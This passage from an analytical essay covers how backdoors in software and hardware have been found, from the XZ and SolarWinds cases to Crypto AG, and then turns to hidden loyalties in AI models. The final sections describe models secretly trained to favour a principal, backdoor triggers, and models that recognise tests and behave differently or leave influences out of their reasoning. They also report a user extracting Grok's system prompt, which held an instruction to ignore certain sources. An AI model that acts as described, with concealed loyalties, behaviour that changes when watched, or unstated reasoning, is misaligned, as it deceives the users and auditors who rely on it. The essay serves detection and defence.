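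Detecting a backdoor depends mostly on finding flaws, so the jump in exploitation is less relevant than it sounds. Better exploitation does help with false alarms, because a model that can write a working exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real. This kind of proof would also work for a backdoor with a fixed password, which anyone can try, but not for the XZ backdoor.

These searches may already be removing planted backdoors without anyone realising it. *ROSA* notes that ordinary bug-finding tools can detect a backdoor disguised as a bug. But a maintainer with a hundred AI-generated reports will probably fix the bugs without asking whether someone planted any of them.

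### A planted release that AI caught

The clearest case of AI finding planted code in 2026 involved axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions, at 00:21 and 01:00 UTC according to Datadog Security Labs. Both versions brought in a second package that installed remote-control software.

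Desimone (2026), who works for the security company Elastic, describes in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* how a tool he had built in an afternoon caught the second version. The tool ran on his laptop, where it watched for new versions of the 15,000 most downloaded packages, compared each with the previous version, and asked an AI model whether the changes were malicious. Elastic's security software had already raised alerts on an infected computer, but nobody at the company had worked out the cause until Desimone's tool flagged axios.

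Sharma's *Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports that another company's AI tool had flagged the package as soon as it appeared. The tool detected, among other things, that axios now required a package that none of its code used. A separate monitor picked up unexpected network connections from machines that had installed it. Elastic and Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sell security products and have an interest in telling such stories, but Trend Micro also reports that automated scanners flagged the malicious package within minutes.

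Getting the warning out was harder. The attackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and deleted StepSecurity's public warning about 20 times before GitHub suspended the account. Desimone's email to npm's security address bounced.

The tools succeeded partly because they had to check only what had changed since the previous version, as PHP's reviewers did, whereas the models in BinaryAudit had to search whole programs. Desimone's tool raised no false alarms over its first weekend, though he warns that the sample was small and that he had tuned it on only one earlier attack. The axios attack was also easy to recognise. Tan's changes to XZ came with reasonable-sounding comments and would have been a much harder test.

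Deliberate search now takes so little effort that it has changed how backdoors are discovered in new versions of popular open-source packages. A scanner can now catch in minutes the kind of attack that puzzled event-stream's users for nearly a month in 2018. There is much less evidence that scanners can find a well-disguised backdoor in old code or in a closed product.

Desimone advises developers to wait, for example seven days, before installing new versions, so that others have time to catch an attack. Waiting would also make discovery less dependent on victims, because a scanner can examine a release before anyone installs it. The LiteLLM attack was discovered only after it froze an engineer's laptop.

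## Backdoors revealed by people or by their own use

Investigators have to decide which system to search before they can compare copies or scan code. In 1984 the NSA searched typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow because an ally had found a bug in its own embassy. Suspicion can also start when the person who benefits from a backdoor uses it too openly.

### GUNMAN: a warning from an ally

The NSA learned of the ally's discovery in August 1983. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, identifies the ally as France and the bugged device as a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, the agency's analysts examined the bug and expected there to be others, because it had taken so much money and work to make. They thought the United States was a likely target.

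The warning did not identify any American equipment, so the NSA decided to replace and examine almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall socket. President Reagan approved the operation, called GUNMAN, in February 1984. The ambassador told his staff they were getting an upgrade, and the NSA took about 11 tons of material back to its headquarters.

About 25 people worked on the search, six days a week. They X-rayed each item and compared the images with known standards. They began with the cipher machines, because many of them expected the bug to be there, and got to the typewriters later. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter, so he X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning the engineers argued about whether he had found a bug, since some typewriters had memory that could explain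 the additional circuits. The large number of circuits inside a metal bar persuaded them that he had.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs, which transmitted what the typist typed to a nearby listening post. Inspectors later found ten more in Moscow and Leningrad. The first bugged typewriter had left for Moscow in October 1976, so the bugs had gone undetected for seven years and nine months.

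An earlier inspection, in 1978, had missed the bugs. A technician examined the embassy's typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and power supply parts, assuming that any modification would be there. Maneki explains that the bugs ran on batteries at the time and left those parts unchanged, although by her dates one mains-powered bug had been shipped the previous November. Also in 1978, inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney, and nobody could work out what it was for.

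The technician who found the coil called it luck, because after looking at so many X-rays he could easily have missed it. He was probably right about that typewriter, but the shipment contained five other bugged machines, and the head of the search had offered $5,000 to anyone who found a bug, so the discovery didn't depend on luck alone.

 The offer and the size of the team made it likely that somebody would find one.

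The 1978 failure suggests that without the warning the bugs would have stayed hidden longer. The search was expensive, and the team used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film at a time when Polaroid made about 3,000 a year. The NSA probably wouldn't have done that on a vague suspicion. Maneki reports no sign that any American was involved, and thinks Soviet agents probably installed the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters. No colleague at the embassy could have revealed the plot, so the warning came from another victim, through the kind of exchange that Mandia later wanted between companies.

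### Crypto AG: suspicious engineers and a revealing speech

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, drew on internal CIA and BND histories that the newspaper obtained with the German broadcaster ZDF. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to everyone else. The Daily Herald's reprint of the investigation, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, dates the first model designed entirely by the NSA to 1967.

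Crypto's own engineers kept noticing that something was wrong. Peter Frutiger suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, and he apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines without permission. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the chief executive, who knew about the operation, fired Frutiger.

The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who NSA officials feared was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested the machines and became convinced they could break the encryption by comparing 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it wouldn't be able to read messages encrypted with it. The algorithm went into 50 machines before managers stopped its use.

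These tests showed that the machines were weak, but not who had weakened them. When the chief executive hinted to some of the researchers that Crypto wasn't free to do what it wanted, they assumed the German government was imposing limits. In 1979 the agencies recruited a respected Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, partly because his reputation would discourage questions. The agencies also wanted weaknesses they could explain as mistakes, which would be deniable backdoors in Thomas and Francillon's sense.

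Customers became suspicious because of how governments used the intelligence. In 1982 Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had helped the British in the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated device, and Argentina went on buying from the company. Four years later, Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin, and so revealed that the United States had read them. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto machines and became more worried about its own.

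In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman who did not know that its machines had been weakened. After his release nine months later, he told Swiss journalists about his growing suspicions. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report alongside Frutiger, whose identity the programme concealed. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The CIA, which had bought out the Germans in 1993, kept the operation going until 2018.

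How long the backdoor went undetected depends on who counts as having detected it. Frutiger seems to have worked it out within ten years of the 1967 model. Swiss television viewers heard the accusation after 27 years, and the documents that proved it became public after 53. Schneier (2020) commented in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known about the backdoor and only the documents were new.

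From autumn 1993, Switzerland's intelligence service had reliable information about who owned Crypto AG and about its weak devices, according to a parliamentary inquiry, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The service began collecting technical details so that it could break the encryption itself. It later worked with the Americans to gather foreign intelligence, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. Someone who discovers a backdoor may therefore have a good reason to keep it secret.

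### Eddie Tipton: a jackpot that nobody could collect

Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which helps run lottery games for US states. On 23 December 2010 he bought a winning Hot Lotto ticket at a shop in Iowa. His job barred him from claiming prizes, and he apparently got others to try to claim this one, according to Nextgov's *Lottery IT Security Pro Accused of Rigging Equipment to Win $14.3 Million* (2015). Other reports put the jackpot at $16.5 million.

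People who win that much money normally collect it, so anyone could see that the unclaimed prize was odd. It led investigators to a fuzzy surveillance video of the buyer, whom some witnesses identified as Tipton. A court convicted him in 2015 on the video and circumstantial evidence, according to the ABA Journal. Prosecutors could not produce a tampered machine, because the number generators he had worked on no longer existed or had lost their data. His lawyer dismissed the tampering claim as speculation.

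The technical evidence came the following year, when Wisconsin's authorities recovered the generator behind a $2 million prize that Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had claimed in 2008. According to *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, a forensic examination found code that stopped the machine from producing random numbers on three particular days of the year. This also weakened the defence's argument in the Iowa jackpot case that Tipton was in Texas at the time and could not have reached the generator, because he could have installed code like this long before the draw.

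A security firm had verified the Wisconsin generator as legitimate. The extra code was added afterwards, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*, so the firm may have done its job well. Comparing the machine in use with the approved version would probably have exposed the change, as a checksum did at Codecov.

The code was recovered about eight years after the Wisconsin prize. Market Realist reports that Tipton later confessed and dates his code to 2005, which would mean it went unrecovered for about eleven years. By 2016 prosecutors had linked him and his associates to five other prizes. Each win added to the evidence because somebody had to come forward to collect the money.

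### What fraud statistics show

Tipton's scheme was workplace fraud committed by technical means, and there are good statistics on how workplace fraud is discovered. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest "Report to the Nations" from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), surveys 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
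|---|---|---|
| Tip-off | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Only 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. Many of the other tips came from customers and vendors. Such figures are therefore weaker evidence than people often assume that insiders are the best detectors. Tips weren't especially quick either, since the frauds they exposed had typically lasted as long as those found by accident.

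Fraud is also an imperfect comparison for covert technical sabotage. The survey includes only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it would have excluded the Athens wiretap. Nobody knows how many undiscovered frauds had a potential informant who stayed silent.

A fraud usually leaves somebody short of money, which a customer or an accountant may notice, but an intruder who copies a message leaves the original with its owner. Fraudsters also tend to attract attention by how they live, and 39% of those in the survey were living beyond their means. At Crypto AG, by contrast, most of the executives directly involved believed in the cause and declined any payment beyond their salaries, according to the Daily Herald.

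Reporting a planted backdoor also differs from reporting a fraud. Employees who informally reported a fraud most often went to their direct supervisor, which is reasonable if the supervisor is honest, but Frutiger's chief executive was part of the operation.

### Who talks, and what happens next

The Crypto AG case gives little reason to expect people who share a secret to reveal it. After the purchase, only one board member knew of the CIA's involvement. Intelligence officers in several countries also knew, and parts of the story leaked, but the full account appeared only after the CIA had sold the company's assets. A smaller group would have had fewer possible informants. In the ACFE survey, one person acting alone committed 51% of the frauds, so those cases had no accomplice who could turn the perpetrator in. No informant has publicly explained who was behind the XZ backdoor.

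Colleagues who had not been told the secret were much better at detecting it. Frutiger, Caflisch and Spoerndli noticed the weaknesses because their work required them to understand the machines. This supports the narrower claim that technically skilled colleagues who are free to run their own tests can be very good at detecting backdoors.

But noticing a problem did not lead them to report it. Frutiger did not appear on television until 17 years after he was dismissed. Caflisch stayed at the company until 1995, and Spoerndli told himself that it might be better if the Americans knew what dictators were doing. They had suspicions but no proof, and they could lose their jobs, which is one argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

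The recipient of a warning must also be able to check it. Argentina had good grounds for suspicion, but it accepted an explanation from the supplier's expert, much as Fedora's developers accepted Jia Tan's. Iran arrested a salesman and then resumed buying the machines. Perhaps neither country had cryptographers who could demonstrate the weakness, or replacing the machines seemed too much trouble. The NSA had only a warning about somebody else's teleprinter, but it had the resources to take an embassy's equipment apart.

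## How much of the record is luck

The four best-documented discoveries started from very different traces, and the backdoors had gone undetected for anywhere from a month to more than three years.

| Case | First trace the finders followed | What they were doing | Time undetected | Missed warnings | What turned suspicion into proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Processor use during failed logins | Measuring a database's speed | 33 days | Memory errors that Freund and Fedora's developers saw weeks earlier | Hostile code in the project's own release |
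| Athens, 2005 | Undelivered text messages and an automatic failure report | Tracing a messaging fault | 7 months | Perhaps overloaded antennas, but the date is disputed | Tapped numbers and rogue programs in stored copies of an exchange's memory |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | An alert about a newly registered phone | Checking a security alert | 263 days | Odd activity on Orion servers at three or more organisations | The implant in the compiled update |
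| Juniper, 2015 | Unknown | Reviewing code, for an unknown reason | About 3 years and 4 months (the constant) | Two break-ins, according to anonymous sources | Unknown; outsiders later compared versions |

In each case, the backdoor left a trace, and someone eventually noticed it, followed it to its cause and recognised the cause as deliberate. The first of these four steps, leaving a trace, usually depended most on chance. The XZ and Athens backdoors drew attention because they malfunctioned, and the SolarWinds implant was discovered through what the intruders did after it let them in. Juniper's altered constant had no effect that a customer could have noticed.

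Chance mattered less where a machine flagged the first sign of trouble. The failure report in Athens and the phone alert at FireEye would have appeared no matter who was on duty, whereas Freund happened to look at a list of running programs. He took a few days to trace the problem. Ericsson took about five weeks, and FireEye took between two and five weeks, depending on which date for its alert is right. Recognizing the backdoor was fairly easy in these three cases because the code clearly didn't belong there. It was harder for Juniper's reviewers to recognize that the constant was wrong, because they had to know which number should have been there.

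### Mistakes by the attackers

The XZ and Athens attacks were discovered because the attackers were clumsy or did more than they needed to, though this may not be true of attacks in general. The XZ backdoor did a lot of unnecessary work, and the Athens intruders disrupted text messages by updating an exchange where they had set up only test numbers.

SolarWinds fits less well. The intruders registered the phone to receive login codes for FireEye's network, so it was probably useful to them, and many companies would have ignored the alert. If they made a mistake, it was attacking a security company, and they may have had little choice if FireEye was on a list of targets they were given.

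We can't tell whether the generalisation holds for Juniper, because the company has never said what drew its reviewers' attention. The constant was not clumsy in any way that a customer could see, but the master password was crude, and somebody may have stumbled on it. Of the other three cases, the generalisation is true of two and partly true of the third.

### Noticing and recognising

The table also suggests that recognising a backdoor is harder than noticing its symptoms. XZ and SolarWinds strongly support this. Freund told Oxide and Friends that he had gone back to the February memory error and thought it would have been enough by itself to expose the problem.

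Jones (2024), the Fedora developer who had looked into the same error, was more doubtful. He wrote after the disclosure that his team would very probably have missed the hostile code even if they had spent days inspecting the release. He is probably right about inspecting it without a clue, but his team had an error that named the function where the backdoor started. Freund's remark is about that clue, though he had the benefit of hindsight. Jones also pointed out that his team's workaround for the error, which they thought was a bug, had disabled the backdoor in the Fedora 40 beta.

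There may have been more warnings about SolarWinds than the three already known. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* lists two support cases that the company came to think were related to the implant. SolarWinds investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, which sounds like the Justice Department's case. It dates the second to November 2020, but Palo Alto Networks told SolarWinds in early October about an attack on its own Orion server, according to its research group, Unit 42. Either SolarWinds dated that report differently, or its list omits the report and the November case came from someone else.

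The Techzine headline *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020* shows how easily people confuse noticing an anomaly with understanding it. According to the article, the department had noticed strange traffic but apparently didn't know what it meant.

The other two cases are weaker evidence that someone noticed a trace early. In Athens, the only possible early trace is the note about overloaded antennas, which may date from after the discovery. At Juniper, Bloomberg's sources said that the company detected intruders in 2012 and 2014, but a break-in is only indirect evidence of a backdoor. The claim that someone noticed a trace early in at least three of the four cases therefore holds only if those sources are right and the break-ins count as traces.

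Comparing the two kinds of failure is also unfair, because people who notice an oddity and misread it often leave a bug report or an email that an investigator can find later, while people who notice nothing leave no record. More than 17,000 companies received the SolarWinds implant, but only a handful are known to have noticed anything odd about an Orion server before FireEye did.

Others could have found the traces too. After the disclosure, Unit 42 searched its logs of internet look-ups for the address the implant contacted and found requests from April to November 2020, with a peak in July. Nobody had searched for that address earlier because nobody knew it was important. In both XZ and SolarWinds, somebody noticed signs of the backdoor long before anyone recognised what they were, but the great majority of people who could have noticed them never did.

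### Skill, alerts and records

Bryan Cantrill, who co-hosts Oxide and Friends, suggested to Freund that his discovery owed less to luck than to digging into strange behaviour. There is a good case for this view. Freund had years of practice with performance problems, Vodafone's exchanges reported their own faults, and FireEye followed its own procedure when an alert it had set up came in. The investigators also had records they had kept for other reasons: Freund's old commands, Ericsson's memory dumps from the exchange, and FireEye's catalogue of earlier break-ins.

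Prevelakis and Spinellis go further and argue that "it's almost impossible to hide secrets in somebody else's system". They compare Athens with a case from 1986, when an accounting error of 75 US cents led Clifford Stoll, a network administrator at a laboratory in California, to an intruder who was selling secrets to the Soviet KGB. Stoll spent ten months on the search, much of it reading thousands of pages of logs. Both cases show that a persistent person with good records can uncover an intrusion from a tiny discrepancy. They are poor evidence that hiding is almost impossible, though, because an intruder who was never detected could not be cited as an example.

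Freund argued that part of the luck was the defenders' own work. He used to be sceptical of protective measures that slow programs down and only make an intruder's task more awkward. After XZ he valued them more, because an intruder who has to get around them is more likely to make noise. The XZ backdoor needed complicated machinery partly because of one such protection, which engineers had added years earlier without XZ in mind. The protection doesn't explain all of the noise, since Freund also thought that most of the delay the backdoor caused was unnecessary.

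The main objection is that even a skilled investigator needs a trace to follow. Freund was as skilled in February as in March, but the trace was weaker in February and he did not find the backdoor. He might have missed the revised backdoor too. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates its arrival in Debian to 27 March, the day before his private warning.

Palo Alto Networks is an even better comparison with FireEye, because both were well-equipped security companies with the same implant. On 29 September 2020 Palo Alto Networks' Orion server contacted the intruders' address, and on 5 October it downloaded a hostile program, which the company's security software blocked at once. Staff isolated the server, investigated and concluded that the attack had failed. "We thought this was an isolated incident," the company's Unit 42 team wrote. FireEye found the implant almost ten weeks later.

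A successful defence can end an investigation too early. Palo Alto Networks had, if anything, a better clue than FireEye, because the attack came through the Orion server, but it had stopped the attack and lost nothing, so it could reasonably close the case. FireEye had to work its way back to Orion from an employee's account. It probably kept looking because it had lost its testing tools and still did not know how the intruders had got in.

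Persistence also takes a lot of work, because strange behaviour is common. Adam Leventhal, the other host of Oxide and Friends, once noticed that his company's VPN software was starting a new program every second, which turned out to be a known bug. Cantrill said that Freund's example had inspired him to pursue an odd error of his own that weekend, and he found an ordinary programming fault. Both hosts think such investigations are worthwhile, and they probably do improve the software, but they will almost never uncover a backdoor.

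By this measure, the XZ discovery depended most on luck, because Freund needed several unrelated circumstances at once. The Athens discovery needed one very lucky event, the faulty update, after which the two companies mostly followed normal practice for an unexplained fault. FireEye's discovery depended on the intruders attacking it, but the company had prepared for an attack. Juniper's discovery might be the least lucky of the four if its staff found the changes in a routine review, or one of the luckiest if a customer's chance remark prompted them to look.

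### Known backdoors are a biased sample

The easier a backdoor is to find, the more likely it is to be among the known cases. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose attackers plant 100 backdoors on the same day. Twenty are noisy, and each has a 90% chance of being found within a year. The other 80 are quiet, and each has a 5% chance per year.

| | Planted | Expected to be found in the first year | Still hidden |
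|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Quiet | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 78 |

Although 80% of the backdoors were quiet, 18 of the 22 known cases (82%) were noisy. Someone who studied only the known cases might conclude that people who plant backdoors are usually careless. The known cases would be an even worse guide to the backdoors still hidden, 97% of which are quiet.

Some of this distortion fades with time. If nobody planted anything new and the chances stayed the same, people would know of about 20 noisy and 18 quiet backdoors after five years, so the two kinds would look about equally common. Finding half of the quiet ones would still take more than 13 years. But attackers keep planting new backdoors, and the noisy ones tend to be found first, so recent discoveries are likely to be less representative than old ones.

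The first year's 22 discoveries are also very weak evidence of how many backdoors remain. Suppose there were 400 quiet backdoors instead of 80, each with a 1% chance of discovery per year. People would still expect to find 18 noisy and 4 quiet ones, but 396 quiet ones would remain hidden. If there were only eight quiet backdoors, each with a 50% chance, people would expect to find the same number, and only four quiet ones would remain. An analyst with only the list of discoveries could not tell these three cases apart.

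The real cases fit the pattern loosely. The XZ backdoor malfunctioned and lasted 33 days. The InterBase password, Juniper's constant and the bugs in the Moscow typewriters caused no known malfunction, and each lasted more than three years. The fit probably looks better than it is, because people tend to call a backdoor noisy after hearing how someone found it.

The record is also biased because it includes only backdoors that someone found and then disclosed. Switzerland's intelligence service kept what it knew about Crypto AG to itself, and the Justice Department's investigation of Orion stayed out of the news for almost three years.

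Some backdoors also disappear before anyone finds them. According to SolarWinds, the intruders began inserting their code into Orion on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems in June, about six months before FireEye's warning. The updates that customers had already installed still contained the implant, but an auditor who examined only SolarWinds' build system that autumn would have missed it. The routine upgrade in Athens and Fedora's workaround for XZ each disabled a backdoor in one place without anyone realising it.

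A group whose backdoor was discovered may also have broken in elsewhere without being noticed. The security company DomainTools cites Volexity's finding that the SolarWinds intruders had stayed in some victims' networks "undetected for several years". DomainTools concluded with high confidence that the group had been active inside networks before February 2020. These break-ins did not necessarily involve a backdoor planted in a product, but they show that the same group could be caught in one place within months and go unnoticed elsewhere for years.

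### Many observers

A backdoor in a widely used product has to escape everyone who uses it. If one observer has a probability p of discovering the backdoor, the probability of missing it is 1 − p. If n observers each have the same chance and are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each observer has a 1% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one finds it is 63% with 100 observers and 95% with 300. If each of the 17,000 companies that received the SolarWinds implant had had only one chance in 10,000 of discovering it, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 82%. This is probably the best argument for Mandia's belief that someone would have uncovered the implant eventually.

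Real observers are not independent, however, and most of the ways they depend on each other make the true figure lower. SolarWinds' customers relied on the same digital signature and often exempted Orion from the same checks, so whatever fooled one tended to fool the others. They also consulted the same few experts, such as Mandiant. People who asked the supplier about an oddity all got their answer from the same source, which for XZ was Jia Tan. People may also look less carefully because they assume others are looking, as may have happened with OpenSSL before Heartbleed.

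Suppose instead that there is an even chance that no customer can see the backdoor, in which case p is zero for everybody, and that p is otherwise 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 observers finds the backdoor falls from 63% to 43%, and it can't exceed 50% however many observers there are. Juniper's constant was invisible to anyone who only watched the firewall's output, so another thousand customers watching that output would have made no difference.

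The number of observers well placed to notice an attack is also much smaller than the number of users. Mandia told Congress that victims are the first to know about most crimes, but that hardly anyone outside a small circle of agencies and security firms is well placed to be the first to notice an attack like the one on SolarWinds. If he is right, n was perhaps a few dozen in that case. He ran one of those firms, so he may have been inclined to keep the list short, but the record of SolarWinds' customers supports him.

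Variety among observers helps more than their number. The XZ memory error appeared only for people who, like Freund and Fedora's developers, compiled their programs with a particular setting. If everyone had used the older default, having more users would not have produced the error.

Observers can also be too separate. The formula counts only complete discoveries, so it leaves out the three organisations that noticed something odd about Orion but could not explain it. Ideally, observers should use different methods, so that they don't all make the same mistake, and tell one another what they see.

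### Collections of cases

Four famous cases are a very small sample. A large survey of how people found backdoors would be much better evidence, and fraud examiners have a survey like this for workplace fraud. The collections of software attacks discussed so far serve other purposes. Unit 42 lists five earlier attacks on software suppliers between 2015 and 2019, including NotPetya, which spread through an update to Ukrainian financial software, and two attacks on CCleaner, a popular maintenance tool. It describes which product the attackers altered or targeted and what happened to the victims, but not how anyone discovered the attacks.

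GitHub's sample of 521 security advisories distinguishes malicious code from mistakes, and the 17 backdoors in the ROSA experiment were chosen to test a search tool. Neither collection was meant to show who makes discoveries or what they were doing at the time, so they provide almost no evidence of how often luck was decisive. PyPI's report on the LiteLLM attack is more useful because it gives the times of the upload and the first warning from a user, but it covers only a couple of attacks.

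A better survey would record when someone planted each backdoor, what the first trace was, whether the finder was looking for a security problem, and who had noticed something earlier. The last item would be the hardest to collect. The public learned of the Justice Department's early suspicion from journalists, and of Fedora's from its public bug reports. A company with private bug reports might have had an equally good warning that outsiders will never hear of.

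Even a complete survey of discovered backdoors would leave out the undiscovered ones. It could show whether audits find different kinds of backdoors from those that users find by accident. It could also show whether people are finding backdoors sooner, but only for backdoors that are eventually found.

### What nobody can infer about the rest

The known cases show that capable people have planted backdoors in important products and that some of these lasted for years. The number of undiscovered backdoors can't be inferred from these cases. Nor can it be inferred that most attackers are careless or that a typical backdoor lasts a few months, because a sample of discovered backdoors would contain careless attackers and short-lived backdoors even if neither were typical.

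Selection bias could hide a large number of quiet backdoors, but it isn't evidence that they exist. Planting one takes skill and often years of work, and perhaps few people try. A long period without discoveries is some evidence that there is little to find, if somebody was looking in a way that would have worked. That is often true for noisy backdoors in popular software, but for something like Juniper's constant, years without a customer complaint meant almost nothing.

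Freund thought it likely that the group behind Jia Tan had tried to get into several projects at first, because relying on XZ alone would have been risky for such a large effort. He guessed that they might have dropped the other attempts once they succeeded with XZ. In that case, he doubted that anyone could realistically ever identify those attempts, because many unpleasant strangers turn up in open-source projects, complain and are never heard from again.

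## What a hidden loyalty in an AI system would leave to notice

The backdoors described so far were in programs or in machines such as typewriters and telephone exchanges, whereas a hidden loyalty would be in an AI model. Suppose a city uses a model to compare bids for road repairs, and someone has secretly trained it to rate one firm's bids slightly higher than they deserve. The model does its other work normally and gives plausible reasons for every rating.

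Researchers usually call this a secret loyalty, and they call whoever benefits the principal. By the definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, somebody must have intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, without the operators, auditors or users being told. The principal could be a government, a company or a single executive. Small changes to the road-repair example turn it into something else:

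| Why the model favours the firm | Intended? | Concealed? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly trained it to | Yes | Yes | Hidden loyalty |
| Its supplier owns the firm and discloses the preference | Yes | No | Open bias |
| The city's published rules give local firms extra points | Yes | No | Disclosed instruction |
| Its training data happened to include many flattering articles about the firm | No | Nobody knew | Unintended preference |

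An openly biased AI system may be unfair, but customers can read about the bias and buy another product. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with open loyalties, while concealed ones need technical solutions. An unintended preference is difficult to distinguish from a hidden loyalty because the model would behave the same way with either. The two would differ only in how they arose, much like an honest programming mistake and a deniable backdoor.

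Definitions of a hidden loyalty differ on who must be unaware of it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* requires that the loyalty be concealed even from the developer. That seems too narrow, since it would exclude cases where a company secretly trained its own product to favour the company.

A hidden loyalty can also be broader than the model backdoors that researchers usually study. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* says that in those backdoors, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the model's response during training. A narrow loyalty works in much the same way, with the firm's name as the trigger and a higher rating as the response. A model with a broad loyalty would judge for itself, in every task, whether and how it could help the firm. Researchers have built test models with narrow loyalties, as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box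 Audits*, but it is an open question whether anyone could build a broad one with current methods.

### Weights and code

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that someone can tamper with either. Ordinary malware scanners can look for hostile code in a model's files, but a hidden behaviour trained into the weights leaves no hostile code for them to find.

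Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. A reviewer could ask what the two lines added to Linux in 2003 were for, but a large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and training adjusts them together. Researchers can partly work out what groups of weights do, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that a model's special regard for someone may be hard to distinguish from its ordinary knowledge about them.

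Comparing versions also helps less with AI models than with ordinary software. The changed constant in Juniper's software was easy to spot by comparing two versions, but another round of training can change a large share of a model's weights even if everyone involved is honest. A checksum can confirm that a company is running the weights it approved, but it will also match if the loyalty was already in those weights, just as SolarWinds' signature was valid on its backdoored updates.

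A hidden loyalty might also lack the symptoms that exposed the XZ and Athens backdoors. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, whichever firm it is writing about, so favouring one firm need not cause a delay. The loyalty need not crash anything or add a file, and training does not change how much space the weights take up.

In one respect, a backdoor in a model may be easier to set off by accident than one in ordinary software. The InterBase password had to be exact, but in Microsoft's test models, partial or garbled versions of a trigger often worked, and in some models a single fragment was enough. The models also tended to repeat parts of the data used to plant the backdoor. However, these models were fairly small, and Microsoft's detection method worked best when the trigger always produced the same response, which is a much clearer target than a slightly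 generous rating.

### Where traces could appear

The model's behaviour is the most obvious place to look. A single generous rating looks like a matter of opinion, so an observer would need many of them. Suppose two firms' bids are equally good, and a disloyal model picks the firm it secretly favours 55% of the time, where an honest model would pick it 50% of the time. An observer would need nearly 800 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A city that hires road builders ten times a year would take almost 80 years to collect that many.

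A tester could run 800 comparisons quickly, but would have to know which firm to test. Testing an honest model on 1,000 firms would make about 50 of them appear to get special treatment, good or bad, by chance. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore calls for tests of the most likely principals, each compared with similar people or organisations that nobody suspects. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always mention it.

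Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the closest thing they have to a log. If the road-repair model wrote that it should help a particular firm, anyone who read the reasoning would know. But a model can leave out what influenced its answer, and people may not understand what it does write. Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

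Training data is a rough counterpart to source code, because people can read it and it shapes what the model does. A crude loyalty might show up there as many documents praising one firm. But reading the data is not enough, because in experiments models have picked up traits from data that looks innocuous. An outside auditor would also need the developer's permission to see the data.

Records of who changed what may be the most useful evidence, because people can read them without understanding the model's weights. A developer could keep approval records, like those that exposed the Linux change, for every dataset, training run and instruction. These records would help less if the person planting the loyalty also approved the changes, as Jia Tan did at XZ.

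Finally, the principal has to gain something, as Eddie Tipton did from his lottery prizes. A rival road builder might notice that one firm started winning more contracts after the city began using the model. That would justify an investigation, but firms win more contracts for many other reasons.

### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

Several public incidents resembling a hidden loyalty involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers questions on his social network, X. Two of them concerned the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before each conversation. A system prompt is ordinary text, so someone with access can change it without retraining the model.

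In February 2025 an X user asked Grok 3 to print all the instructions it followed when answering who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was. According to eWeek, a technology news site, one instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

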